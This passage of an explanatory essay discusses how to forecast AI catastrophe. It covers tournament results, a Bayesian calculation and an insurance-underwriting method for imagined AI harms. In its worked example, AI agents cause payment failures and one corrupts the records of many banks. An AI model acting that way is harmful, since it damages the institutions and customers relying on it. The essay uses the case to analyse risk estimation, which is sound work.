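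These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts in which powerful AI arrives slowly. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill people, because a forecaster can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right that companies and governments will keep it under control. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation in the tournament between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the events of the next few years may not settle their dispute.

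Even waiting until 2100 might not settle it. Suppose someone considers the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally credible about an AI catastrophe, to which they gave 12% and 2.13%. If no catastrophe happens, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the experts had the better estimate at:

0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.9787) ≈ 47%

After almost 80 years without a catastrophe, that person's confidence in the experts would have fallen only from 50% to 47%. Catastrophes are too rare for forecasters to build a convincing record in a few years, as they can with elections.

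### Scenario writing combined with underwriting

All of these methods assume that somebody has already thought of the event. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main obstacle for AI, because many of its possible harms have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. They propose a repeated process:

1. One group writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might have stopped them.
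2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each.
3. Decision-makers combine the results, and the writers start again.

American terrorism insurance is the model for this. The government requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One recent exercise specified a car bomb containing radioactive caesium, the street corner in Atlanta where it exploded, and the wind direction, so insurers could check which buildings and workers they covered in the affected area.

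Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss up to time t is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events and each Z is the cost of one. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the number of events a year multiplied by their average cost. Suppose AI agents cause one payment failure a year, costing $200 million. An insurer that uses only past events expects to lose $200 million a year. If scenario writers describe an agent that corrupts the records of many banks, and underwriters judge this a once-in-50-years event costing $50 billion, the expected annual loss rises by $1 billion to $1.2 billion.

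The separation between writers and underwriters is the best part of the proposal. People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Someone who has spent a month on a scenario is therefore a bad judge of its odds. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriters to calm some fears by giving low probabilities to stories that turn out to be implausible when somebody works through the steps.

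But terrorism insurers have to guess only the chance of an attack, because they know from physics how far caesium spreads and from their own files what each building is worth. For an AI that corrupts bank records, underwriters would have to guess the duration and cost as well as the probability. The simple formula also assumes that events are independent, which would be a poor assumption if one flaw affected agents at many companies.

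Relying on underwriters to assess probabilities seems most promising for losses in the billions, where they can compare related claims and would lose money if they were wrong. They have no such incentive to price the risk of human extinction accurately, because they would never have to pay a claim.
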